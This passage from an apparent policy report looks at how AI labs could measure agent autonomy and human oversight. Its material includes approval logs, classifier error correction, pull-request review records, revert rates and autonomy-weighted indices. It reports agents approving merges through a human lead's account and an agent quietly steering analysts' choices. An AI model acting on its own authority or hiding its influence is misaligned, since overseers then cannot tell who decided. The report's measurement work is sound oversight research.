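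Approval records can also overstate human supervision. Suppose an engineer permits file edits for the rest of a session, and the agent then makes 100 edits. In an interactive session, Claude Code logs one approval by the user and 100 automatic ones. In a non-interactive session, which a script or another program runs, it attributes all 101 approvals to the user. A company that counted human approvals in both would conclude that the non-interactive sessions had more supervision, when they probably had less.

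Interruptions are just as ambiguous. A rising rate can mean that users are paying closer attention or that the agent is performing worse, and Anthropic found that 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Counting only interruptions would also miss about nine in ten corrections in the data from Baumann and colleagues. They found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back in about half, mostly by waiting for the agent to finish and then telling it what was wrong. In the same data, Claude asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted, whereas Anthropic found that Claude asked more often than users interrupted. The two studies cover different users and may also define a clarification question differently.

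Staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, but shorter sessions alone could produce this fall without anyone granting more autonomy. An engineer who intervenes in 9% of turns will do so 5.4 times in a session of 60 turns and 3.3 times in one of 37. The rise in success on hard tasks makes Anthropic's interpretation plausible, but interventions per hour of agent work, or per completed task, would test it better than interventions per session.

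*AI Agent Autonomy* tries to measure supervision directly, as the share of a turn's time in which a person was active. Supervision was low, at 30% or less, in 9% of the shorter turns and 83% of the longest ones. Much of that difference arises because the same amount of activity is a smaller share of a longer turn. One minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute turn. Time a person spends silently watching the agent may not count as active at all.

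Other gaps come from information missing from the log. Anthropic can't reliably join API calls into sessions, so an overnight job of 400 calls becomes 400 separate items, and a model has to grade each one without seeing the whole job. Sampling by call also gives that job 400 chances of selection, compared with one for a single-call job. A customer's staff may also use software that Anthropic never sees to check everything the agent produces, which makes the work look more autonomous than it was.

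The most delegated work may be missing from these logs altogether. The study of 400,000 sessions and the February Claude Code figures cover only interactive use, so neither includes an agent that a script launches every night with no person at the keyboard. Anthropic describes non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity. A laboratory that used these methods to measure its own research would leave out the category that a government would most want to know about.

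### How well models grade sessions

A model that reads transcripts can correct some of these errors, for example by classifying a user's message as a complaint rather than a new task. The value of these corrections depends on how often the model's labels match a careful person's.

Anthropic checked by hand some of Claude's judgements about whether a human was involved in an API call. Claude was nearly always right when it found no involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Many transcripts contain text from a person who isn't directing the work, such as a customer's message that an agent is sorting. The 73% figure for human involvement is therefore an upper bound, and the true share is probably lower.

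Baumann and colleagues report more detailed figures, though for labels that only resemble autonomy. For each task, two people independently labelled 90 examples and then settled their disagreements. With ten more from a practice round, this gave 100 agreed labels, which the team used to score several models. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and the accuracy of the model the team chose.

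| Judgement | Two people agreed | Kappa | Model matched the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the user push back? (yes or no) | 94% | 0.89 | 79% |
| What kind of pushback, if any? | 89% | 0.83 | 67% |
| What kind of user was this? | 79% | 0.66 | 69% |

The last row is probably the closest to an autonomy level. One of its categories, "vague requester", covers users who give broad instructions and leave many decisions to the agent. People found this judgement the hardest of the three, and the model was wrong on nearly a third of sessions. Cost also limited accuracy. A model judging pushback has to read the whole session up to each message, so the team used a cheap model even though a more expensive one had matched the key better, at 83% on the yes-or-no question.

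When the two people instead rated each session's success from 0 to 100, they ranked the sessions in a broadly similar order (a rank correlation of 0.76), but their scores agreed much less well (0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement). Autonomy scores may well behave the same way. That fits Anthropic's advice to use its 1-to-10 scores for comparing actions with one another, and gives another reason to distrust small changes in a laboratory's average.

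For its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic compared the model's labels with automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code had recorded code changes. This supports the labels for the kind of work, but the records don't show who made each decision, so they can't be used to check labels of autonomy in the same way. The company also found that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on the majority of sessions, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because a majority is a low standard and both models could make the same mistake.

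Even a grader who reads a transcript without error could be wrong about who made a decision. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. A transcript from such a session shows the agent listing options and the person choosing one, so a grader would reasonably credit the decision to the person.

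### Correcting a classifier's count

A classifier with known error rates can still give a good estimate of the total, even though it gets many individual sessions wrong. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 sessions, of which 100 (10%) are truly delegated. Its classifier catches 85% of the delegated sessions, a rate that statisticians call its sensitivity. It also mislabels 5% of the other sessions as delegated, which is its false-positive rate. It will flag 85 of the 100 delegated sessions and 45 of the 900 others, so the laboratory will report 130 sessions, or 13%:

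reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

0.13 = 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.05

More than a third of the flagged sessions are mistakes. The false-positive rate is low, but it applies to nine times as many sessions. Rearranging the equation gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

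0.10 = (0.13 − 0.05) ÷ (0.85 − 0.05)

The uncorrected figure also understates growth. If delegation doubles to 20%, the reported share rises by only about 60%, to 21%. With these error rates, a government relying on the reported share would overestimate delegation when it is below a quarter of sessions and underestimate it when it is above a quarter.

All of this requires the two error rates, which can't come from the classifier's own output. A reported 13% is consistent with a true share of 10% and the error rates above, but equally consistent with no delegation and a false-positive rate of 13%. Measuring the error rates requires taking a random sample of sessions, determining without the classifier which ones were delegated, and comparing the results with the classifier's labels. The sample must include sessions that the classifier labeled as assisted, because checking only the 130 flagged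 sessions would reveal the 45 false alarms but none of the 15 delegated sessions that it missed.

The sample also has to be large. In 100 random sessions, about 90 would be undelegated, and the classifier would mislabel four or five of those on average. By chance it could easily mislabel two or eight, which would put the corrected share at 13% or about 5%, respectively. Checking 1,000 sessions narrows the range to roughly 8% to 12%, counting only the uncertainty in the false-positive rate.

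For Anthropic's API data, the correction would instead raise the estimated share of unattended calls. If Claude almost never labels an attended call as unattended, the false-positive rate is close to zero, and the formula reduces to dividing the measured share by the sensitivity. Suppose Claude classified the remaining 27% of calls as unattended and catches 85% of unattended calls. The true share would then be about 32%.

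Checking by hand is difficult. Anthropic warns that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. Baumann's two annotators disagreed on 5 of 90 messages even about whether the user had pushed back, a rate at least as high as the 5% false-positive rate in the example. Unlike an outside researcher, a laboratory can ask the engineer who ran the session. The engineer can usually remember the next day whether they watched the agent or went home, which neither the log nor the transcript records.

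The check needs repeating whenever the classifier or the work changes. If the laboratory switches to a better classifier that mislabels only 2% of undelegated sessions, the reported share drops from 13% to about 10% even though the engineers work exactly as before. Running the old and new classifiers on the same hand-checked sessions would show how much of a drop comes from the switch. Error rates measured on short, conversational sessions probably don't apply to overnight runs, so the correction will gradually become less accurate as agents take on longer jobs.

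## What happens between the agent's output and the merge

The overnight log ended at 08:57, when the agent opened a pull request. The fourth digit, which records who checked the result, depends on what the engineer did next. If the engineer spent the morning reading the new attention code and rerunning its tests, a person supervised the result even though nobody watched the run, and the four digits are 0110. If the engineer merged the change at 08:58, nobody supervised the run or the result, and the digits are 0111. The log is identical in both cases, so any evidence of the difference has to come from the history of the pull request.

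### The records a pull request leaves

Suppose the agent opens a pull request for the sparse-attention change on GitHub, the code-hosting platform that supplies the data for most research on agents' code. GitHub stores the account the agent used, the time and the lines changed. The agent may also add a tag, such as a line naming it as co-author. A colleague reviews the change and comments on particular lines, and the engineer or the agent edits the code in response. The colleague then approves the change and someone merges it. If the change later breaks something, an engineer can revert it with a new pull request.

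| Step | Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Account, agent tag, size | That AI worked on the change | How much AI wrote |
| Review | Reviewer's account, comments | That someone engaged with the code | Reading that produced no comment |
| Editing | Edits after the first comment | That review altered the code | Whether a person asked for the edit |
| Approval | Account, version, time | The longest the review can have taken | Whether a person decided |
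| After the merge | Reverts, later fixes | That someone found a fault | Faults that nobody noticed |

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) tested how much such records show by comparing GitHub's records with saved transcripts of agent sessions for just under three weeks of work. Manji is the technical lead at the financial technology startup mentioned earlier, where agents approved changes through the lead's account. Agents submitted all 86 pull request approvals made from that account during the period. Manji had made the decision for some of them and left others to the agent, but neither Manji nor GitHub recorded who had decided each one.

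The opposite error, mistaking a person's decision for an agent's, also happens. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) examined 54 merged pull requests whose approver appeared to be an agent. In 33 of them, a person had finished reviewing the change before a bot account carried out the merge. Manji's remedy of recording who made the decision separately from whose account acted on it would help in both situations.

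### Fifty hours of reviewing

The simplest measure of checking is the share of changes that a person reviewed. It becomes unreliable when the number of changes grows faster than the time available to review them. Suppose a team has 50 reviewer-hours a week and 400 changes to review, which allows 7.5 minutes each. If agents double the number to 800 and the team still reviews and approves them all, each change gets 3.75 minutes, but the share reviewed stays at 100%. In the same 50 hours, the team could instead spend 7.5 minutes on each of 400 changes and merge the other 400 unread, and the share would drop to 50%.

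He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a doubling of this kind at a mid-sized business software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it.

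The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore roughly doubled, and reviewing changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
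| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The yes-or-no measure fell by about a quarter, but the share with a written human comment fell by nearly half. The median reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month but roughly doubled the number of changes they approved without comment. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. In the invented team, that growth would cut reading time from about 13 seconds a line to under four.

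Time to merge was misleading too. He and colleagues tracked the 90th percentile of time from first edit to merge or closure for pull requests. It peaked at about 66 hours in 2025, then fell because more changes skipped careful human review, some of them through automatic approval. For pull requests that received a written human comment, the figure was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the growth.

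Reviewers in public AI projects now comment less per line of code, a decline that a yes-or-no measure of whether a person reviewed each pull request misses almost completely. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed 2,135 open-source repositories from AI developers and larger organisations' AI projects. Among pull requests with no detectable AI use, people reviewed close to 80% in both early 2024 and spring 2026, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate by June 2026. For pull requests with detectable AI use, the rate fell to 36% of the same baseline. Some of the decline may come from wordier code or from generated files, which the line counts include, so it doesn't measure lost attention exactly.

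### Estimating how closely someone looked

A better estimate would compare the time a reviewer had with the time needed to read the change. If careful reading takes two seconds a line, a 300-line change needs ten minutes, and someone who approves it after one minute almost certainly hasn't read it closely. A long delay is much weaker evidence of careful reading, because a pull request can wait in a queue for ten hours before someone approves it in ten seconds.

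Comments have the reverse problem. A specific comment is good evidence that someone read at least part of the change, but a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong has nothing to write. A company could therefore sort merged changes into four groups:

- No person reviewed the change.
- A person approved it without comment, too quickly to have read it.
- A person approved it without comment after enough time to read it.
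- A person commented on the code or asked for edits.

Silent approvals that allowed enough time to read the change should count as unknown. At the company He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests were approved silently, so counting them all as read or all as unread could completely change the result.

Even this estimate goes wrong in ordinary cases, since someone can fully review a three-line correction in 15 seconds. Adjusting for length fixes that problem but creates others, because one changed line in a model's training settings can need an hour of review and 2,000 lines of generated test data only a minute.

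Review can also happen in conversation. An engineer may question the agent about its code for an hour and fix two mistakes before opening the pull request, and a colleague who sat beside them may then approve it at once. GitHub would show a hasty approval, even though both people understood the change well. The engineer's own reading can appear as a review if the pull request comes from the agent's account, but it leaves no review record if the pull request comes from the engineer's account, because the engineer is then listed as the author.

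A count of human comments on pull requests would overstate how much people evaluated agents' code, because some of those comments are instructions to AI tools. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 26% of people's comments on agent-written pull requests were such instructions, for example to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on human-written pull requests in the same repositories. The remaining comments ranged from detailed criticism to "looks good to me". The researchers combined these because their annotators often disagreed about where to draw the line.

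A change that one AI writes and another approves has no human check, so its fourth digit remains 1 however good the review is. AI reviewers may well find faults that people miss, and *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) argues that human comments are a poor standard for judging them, since people nitpick and overlook valid problems. A company should record AI review in a separate field, because it affects how safe the change is without making the work less autonomous. In one mixed case, an engineer at Manji's startup had agents review the code, then checked their findings and made the decision, which is human involvement but not the same as reading the code.

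*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) found that 45% of pull requests reviewed only by AI were merged, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. These merge rates don't show how good AI review is, because the AI reviews may have been less useful or people may not have reviewed changes they never intended to merge.

Missing tags can make an agent's work look like a person's. Of the 657 pull requests that Manji linked to agents, only 229 carried an explicit tag. Bodkin and colleagues note that the command-line version of Codex adds no trackable tag by default, and that teams can erase tags when they squash a change's separate edits into one. Tags and usage logs also don't always match. A study by He and colleagues found that 36 of the 113 developers with no logged AI use had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written.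 Better tagging alone could therefore sharply raise the reported share of delegated work.

### Agent pull requests on GitHub

Most large studies of agents' pull requests use a dataset called AIDev. It contains 932,791 pull requests by coding agents, with fuller records for 33,596 of them from repositories with at least 100 stars, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). AIDev identifies agents from their accounts, labels and edit histories, so it misses agents that left no such trace. It also doesn't distinguish pull requests that an agent submitted autonomously from those that a person told it to submit, according to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026). An agent's name on a pull request therefore doesn't establish that the work was delegated.

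In the smaller set, Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests, only AI review for 23%, and visible human involvement in 16%. These figures don't establish that unread agent code is widely merged, because some of these pull requests were never merged and people may have read others without commenting. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans, people were visibly involved in 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans', so much of the missing review seems to reflect how these projects treat everyone's code.

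*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) did find a difference. Among contributors without special privileges in a project, 83% of human-written pull requests received outside review, compared with 64% of agents'. The gap remained after the study controlled for change size and repository popularity. The results may conflict because the two samples cover different projects and contributors.

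The definition of review matters at least as much. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) also used AIDev, but kept only closed pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars. It excluded those without human comments, which made up just 11% of the total, whereas Duma and colleagues saw no human involvement in 84% of their sample. More popular projects probably have more reviewers, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The studies probably also counted different kinds of comment. If a rule required laboratories to report "the share of agent changes without human review" but didn't define human review, their answers would be similarly incompatible.

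Acceptance rates also depend heavily on the project. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that 87% of pull requests from agents that didn't disclose themselves were merged, compared with 79% of human-written ones. Within the same repository, however, the agents' merge rate was about four percentage points lower than the human rate. The agents had apparently done more of their work in projects that accept most changes. A high acceptance rate in one laboratory could mean that its agents write good code or that their code gets little review.

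### What a low revert rate shows

In the study by He and colleagues, pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times while reverts per developer grew about 1.4 times, so reverts did not rise as a share of pull requests. The researchers also checked whether developers had to fix AI-written changes soon afterwards. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so the extra activity was not noticeably concentrated in repairs.

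A flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but poor evidence that people were still reviewing the code properly. The rate could also have stayed flat because silent approvals had never caught many faults, AI reviewers caught the ones that people used to find, the AI's code improved, or some faults went unnoticed.

A revert also happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) therefore tracked what happened to individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects. Developers changed or removed agents' lines at about the same overall rate as human-written lines, but they corrected agents' lines at a 46% higher rate, mostly through bug fixes, security fixes and reverts. In projects where the share of changes merged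 without review was ten percentage points higher, agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance on average. This doesn't prove that the missing reviews caused the extra maintenance, because careless projects may both skip review and give agents harder conditions to work in.

Such results also depend on method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) lists choices that vary between studies, including how long to follow the code and whether to compare it only within the same repository. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a study in which no agent's code needed more follow-up changes than human code, although pull requests from one agent, Devin, were reverted more often. Reverts and follow-up changes evidently measure different things.

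In AI research, a serious error may not cause a visible failure. If the agent accidentally tests the sparse-attention model on text the model was trained on, the code still runs and the score looks excellent, so nobody sees a reason to revert the change. The team may then spend months building on a false result.

Like Google's count of rollbacks, even a perfect record of faults would not show how much a person was involved. If engineers review less and the revert rate stays low, they may reasonably decide to read even less, so a low rate could be an early sign of more delegation.

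### Defects by level of oversight

Chan and colleagues propose a metric that combines review depth with the defects found afterwards. A company would sample AI-generated outputs, such as pull requests, analyses of experiments and training-run monitoring logs. For each one, it would record whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review it was and how much AI helped, along with any defects, their severity and when they were found. It would then report the share of outputs with defects, and the time to discovery, separately for each level of oversight.

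An invented laboratory with 1,000 AI-written changes a month shows why the separation matters:

| Changes with defects | Closely reviewed | Merged unread | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 16 of 800 (2%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) |
| June | 2 of 200 (1%) | 24 of 800 (3%) | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) |

The overall defect rate stays at 2.6%, although the laboratory has gone from reading most changes to reading few. Better models have reduced defects in both groups, but more of the changes are now in the group with the higher rate. A government that received only the overall rate would see no difference.

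Closely reviewed work could have more defects than less closely reviewed work even if review helps, because reviewers tend to spend longer on risky changes. Close review also uncovers defects that would stay hidden in unread code. A company could reduce this difference in detection by having people inspect a random sample from both groups equally closely some weeks after the merge. To learn how much review itself helps, it would have to assign some comparable changes at random to close or light review before merging them.

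Chan and colleagues expect this metric to take more effort than their other oversight metrics, partly because people and AI often write an output together and partly because experts can disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis. Companies may also be reluctant to publish evidence that their oversight is failing. Figures from two companies won't be comparable if one counts a quick glance as human review and the other counts only a detailed audit.

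Bodkin and colleagues suggest checking directly whether people understand the work. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible for it to explain its design, behaviour and results without help from AI. This would credit people who read the work without leaving comments, and expose approvals given without understanding. If 10% of a laboratory's projects would fail such an audit, auditing 22 chosen at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. That sample is large enough to challenge a claim that people understand everything they merge, but too small to distinguish reliably between failure rates of 10% and 20%. The method still needs a trial at a leading AI company.

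## Turning autonomy levels into a weighted measure

Usage logs and review records let a laboratory assign an autonomy level to each job. To combine the levels into one figure, it must also decide how much an accepted completion counts beside a change that an agent made overnight. An autonomy-weighted measure is a usage total in which each piece of work counts for more the less a person was involved. The simplest version multiplies the amount of work at each level by a weight and adds up the results:

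A = Σ (w × v)

Here v is the number of units of work at a level, w is that level's weight, from 0 to 1, and A is the weighted total. When every weight is 1, A equals the raw volume. The formula is an illustration, not a published standard, and so are the variants below unless a source is named.

A laboratory that hires more people will probably raise A even if everyone works as before. A share avoids this:

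S = Σ (w × v) ÷ (Σ v + u)

where u is the work that people did without AI, in the same units. Unaided work has a weight of zero, so it appears only in the denominator. Without u, a laboratory whose only use of AI all month was one small job that an agent did alone would score 100%.

### How much depends on the weights

Suppose a laboratory does slightly less work with AI in the second of two months but delegates more of that work. All the numbers are invented.

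| | Month one | Month two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline units | 600 | 500 | −17% |
| Chat units | 300 | 300 | 0% |
| Delegated units | 100 | 180 | +80% |
| Raw volume | 1,000 | 980 | −2% |
| A, with weights 0.1, 0.4 and 1 | 280 | 350 | +25% |
| A, with weights 0.5, 0.7 and 1 | 610 | 640 | +5% |

If people also do 400 units of work without AI each month, the share of work that involves AI stays at 71%, but S rises from 20% to 25% with the first set of weights.

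A rises under both sets of weights. The laboratory has in effect exchanged 100 inline units for 80 delegated ones, so A rises as long as an inline unit counts for less than 0.8 of a delegated one. The size of the increase is much less certain. Inline and chat work, which didn't grow, makes up 64% of the month-one total with the first weights and 84% with the second. The larger this share is, the more it dilutes the growth in delegation. A government that saw only a 5% rise in A could easily miss that delegated work had grown by 80%.

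Comparisons between laboratories are even more sensitive to the choice of weight, because the ranking can reverse. Suppose Lab X has 1,000 inline units and 50 delegated ones, and Lab Y has 200 and 120. If a delegated unit counts for 1 and an inline unit for 0.1, X leads by 150 to 140. If an inline unit counts for 0.05, X trails by 100 to 130. The ranking changes at an inline weight of 0.0875, and it would be hard to argue from a description of inline suggestions that the right weight is above or below that.

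Published estimates can be just as sensitive. The January edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) weights the tasks that Claude covers by Claude's success rate and each task's importance. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's forecast of AI's effect on productivity fell by half when the company took Claude's failures into account. Success is separate from autonomy, since an agent that works alone all night and produces nothing usable has still been highly autonomous. A laboratory therefore has to decide whether to include failed jobs in v.

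### Choosing the unit of work

The choice of unit matters as much as the weights, because each possible unit overcounts something different. Two of the obvious units also have no value for work done without AI, so they can't be used to calculate the share.

| Unit | What it over-counts | Value for unaided work |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Jobs with much rereading and retrying | None |
| Agent hours | Slow, stuck or parallel agents | None |
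| Merged changes | Small, split or low-value changes | Yes |
| Human-equivalent time | Work that nobody would have done by hand | Yes, the hours people spent |

Delegated work already uses so many more tokens than assisted work that weighting token counts by autonomy level counts autonomy twice. With the token counts given earlier for the three versions of the sparse-attention change, either set of weights would give the agent's version more than 96% of the total. Token counts can also grow far faster than research plausibly does. OpenAI reports that median output tokens per active user in its research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026.

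Large teams of agents cause a similar problem for agent hours. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in fluid dynamics. If all of them ran throughout, the project used about 880,000 agent hours, or about 110,000 eight-hour workdays. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the case to argue that any ratio of AI activity to human activity will now be "bloated". The total also depends on which hours count. The report quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so counting whole sessions would give about five times as many hours as counting active time. OpenAI's own figure adds up subagents and agents running at the same time, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*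 explains.

Merged changes can be counted for assisted, delegated and unaided jobs alike, but the count treats a corrected typo and a new training method as equal, and it leaves out experiments whose code nobody merged. The count also rises when code becomes easier to produce. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, includes a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very little value.

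Human-equivalent time is how long a skilled person would need to do the task without AI. If an agent spends ten hours stuck on a one-hour fix, that counts as one hour, and if ten agents split an eight-hour job, their combined work counts as eight. This makes it the best of the four in principle, though it is the hardest to measure.

A company could also weight tasks by their monetary value. Anthropic estimated the value of Claude Code tasks by comparing them with freelance job postings, and found that the typical task's value rose by about 25% over seven months. Prices reflect skill as well as time, so an hour of difficult debugging counts for more than an hour of formatting. But if agents became good at debugging, freelancers would probably have to charge less for it, and the measured amount of AI work could fall because AI had improved.

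### A weight based on human time

The weights so far have been arbitrary. One way to tie them to something measurable is to compare the time people spent on a job with the time it would have taken them without AI:

w = 1 − h ÷ H

where h is the time people spent instructing, steering and reviewing, and H is the human-equivalent time. An eight-hour task that took two human hours scores 0.75. A 60-minute task that inline completions cut to 50 minutes scores 0.17, with the 50 minutes of typing counted as human time. On this basis, the ranking of Lab X and Lab Y depends on whether completions save three minutes in each hour or six.

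If H is also the unit of work, each job contributes H × (1 − h ÷ H) = H − h. The weighted total is then the number of human hours saved, and S is those hours as a fraction of the total human-equivalent time. A share of 75% means people did four hours' worth of work for every hour they spent.

This weight gives sensible scores to the two jobs that the autonomy scales disagreed about. The sixty-hour weekend script scores close to zero because an engineer without an agent would also have left it to run and read the table on Monday, so h and H are nearly equal. The ten-minute investigation might have taken the engineer an hour alone. If watching it and checking the answer took fifteen minutes, it scores 0.75. But a score near zero for the script is badly wrong for someone worried about what an agent might do unwatched over a weekend.

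The weight also doesn't separate assisted from delegated work. Suppose an engineer directs every step of a debugging chat and in one hour fixes a fault that would otherwise have taken eight. The chat scores 0.875, more than the eight-hour delegated task that needed two human hours, even though an agent chose the steps only in the delegated task. A laboratory that uses this weight should report the hours saved separately for assisted and delegated work.

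Skipping review also raises the weight. Suppose the two human hours on the delegated task were 15 minutes of instruction, 45 minutes of steering and an hour of review. Merging the result unread would raise the weight from 0.75 to 0.875. A measure of autonomy should rise in this case, but the rise could mean either that the agent needed less help or that people stopped checking its work. Recording review time separately would distinguish the two. Some jobs would have a negative weight, such as a one-hour fix that takes 90 minutes to explain and correct. The laboratory should keep these negative values when it totals hours saved, because replacing them with zero would count the time AI saved but ignore the time it wasted.

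h is difficult to measure in practice because an engineer who watches four agents for an hour spends one hour in total, not four. Chan and colleagues propose automated time tracking that would show how researchers divide their time between activities, including oversight. They expect this to take somewhat more effort than counting staff or compute, partly because of privacy concerns.

A laboratory could time a random sample of jobs at each autonomy level, instead of every job, and use the result as that level's weight in the original formula. The weight should come from the sample's total hours rather than the average of its scores. For the eight-hour and one-hour tasks above, the average score is 0.46, but people spent two hours and 50 minutes on nine hours' worth of work, which gives a weight of 0.69. If better agents later reduce the human time needed for delegated jobs, the weight will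 rise. The laboratory would then have to calculate earlier months with both the old and new weights to show how much of any increase came from the revision.

### Estimating the time without AI

H is hard to know because it is the time the work would have taken without AI, and nobody did it that way. The most direct method is to pay someone to do the task without AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, hired programmers and timed them on its test tasks, as Understanding AI describes. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took them about eight hours. This method is feasible for a fixed set of test tasks, but not for everything a laboratory's agents do in a month. It also becomes more expensive as agents take on longer jobs, since timing one person on a 40-hour task takes a full working week. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model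 capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the model capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

The answer also depends on who the skilled person is. The engineer who wrote the attention code might write the sparse version in two days, while a capable newcomer might need two weeks. As agents write more of the code, fewer engineers will know it well, so H could grow for the same task, which would raise the measured share even if AI did nothing new.

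Asking engineers for their own estimates is easy, but the answers may be poor. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the weight the report gave to a survey of how staff used the company's model. Its reasons included the survey's sample size and framing, and earlier METR research showing that calibrated answers to similar questions are hard to get.

A model can estimate H for every job at little cost. Anthropic's researchers had Claude read transcripts and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise groups researchers' agent tasks by the estimated time a person would need.

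Errors in these estimates affect the hours saved more than they affect the weight. If a task took two human hours, the results are:

| Estimate of H | Weight | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.50 | 2 |
| 8 hours | 0.75 | 6 |
| 16 hours | 0.88 | 14 |

Halving the eight-hour estimate cuts the hours saved by two-thirds, and doubling it increases them to more than twice the original figure. A laboratory could reduce the bias by having engineers do a small random sample of tasks without AI, then scaling the model's estimates to match the times they took, much as hand-checked sessions are used to correct a classifier's count.

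### Work that nobody would have done by hand

Even a perfect estimate of H can mislead when no person would have spent that time on the work. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of their work with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done.

Suppose an agent builds a page of charts that would take a person eight hours, and the engineer spends six minutes on it. Counting all eight hours credits AI with saving 7.9 hours, although nobody would have spent eight hours on the charts. Counting nothing can also be wrong, because an experiment that was previously too laborious to run may turn out to be important. A compromise is to cap H at the most time the team would have been willing to spend. If the engineer would have spent at most one hour on the charts, the agent saved 54 minutes.

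A reader commenting on the Redwood Research blog objects more broadly that "fraction of work done by AIs" is a relatively useless measure, because having AIs changes what work a company does. For example, a hypothetical research team might spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week on code and 20 on everything else. If agents cut the human time per piece of code by 90% and the team responds by producing four times as much code, coding takes eight hours and leaves 32 for everything else.

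With the old mix of work, half the job is 90% automated, so the share is 45%. With the new mix, the team does 80 hours' worth of coding and 32 hours' worth of other work in 40 hours, so the share is 64%. But if each advance needs code and other work in fixed proportions, the team's progress has risen by only 60%, because other work has risen only from 20 hours to 32, and the team can't use much of the extra code.

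Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, considers the limiting case in which the rest of research is a strict bottleneck. In that case, code output has a ceiling no matter how fast coding becomes, if no code is wasted. One reader adds that if coding originally took half of research time, the ceiling is double the old output. If output grows beyond that, either some of the code is surplus or the other work was less of a bottleneck than assumed.

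Economists face the same difficulty when they measure inflation, because people buy different things as prices change. They can price a fixed basket of goods or the basket people buy now. One could likewise calculate the share using last year's mix of research tasks and again using this year's. Using last year's mix keeps a surge in easily produced code from raising the figure, but it leaves out new kinds of work, a problem Epoch AI also lists for a metric built on its task ratings. Publishing both figures would at least show how much of the rise came from AI changing what people chose to do.

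### A published autonomy-weighted index

The closest published proposal to the weighted sum comes from the technology company G42 and is for measuring how deeply any organisation uses AI, not for AI research in particular. Rajah, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)*, score a single task by multiplying five numbers:

score = novelty × tokens × leverage × complexity × autonomy

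Novelty runs from 1 for a prompt unlike the user's recent ones to 0 for an exact repeat. Leverage depends on the user's seniority, and complexity on the type of task. A user's score over time also takes into account how often and how recently they used AI. The autonomy multiplier is

1 + γ × ln(1 + u)

where u adds up the steps an agent took without intervention and the hours it was actively running. In their simulations, Rajah and colleagues set γ to 0.18 and counted 0.18 for each step and 1.6 for each hour. The overnight job in the earlier log, with 410 tool calls in a little over five hours, would get a multiplier of about 1.8. A job twice as long would get only 1.9, because the logarithm is there to stop very long runs from dominating.

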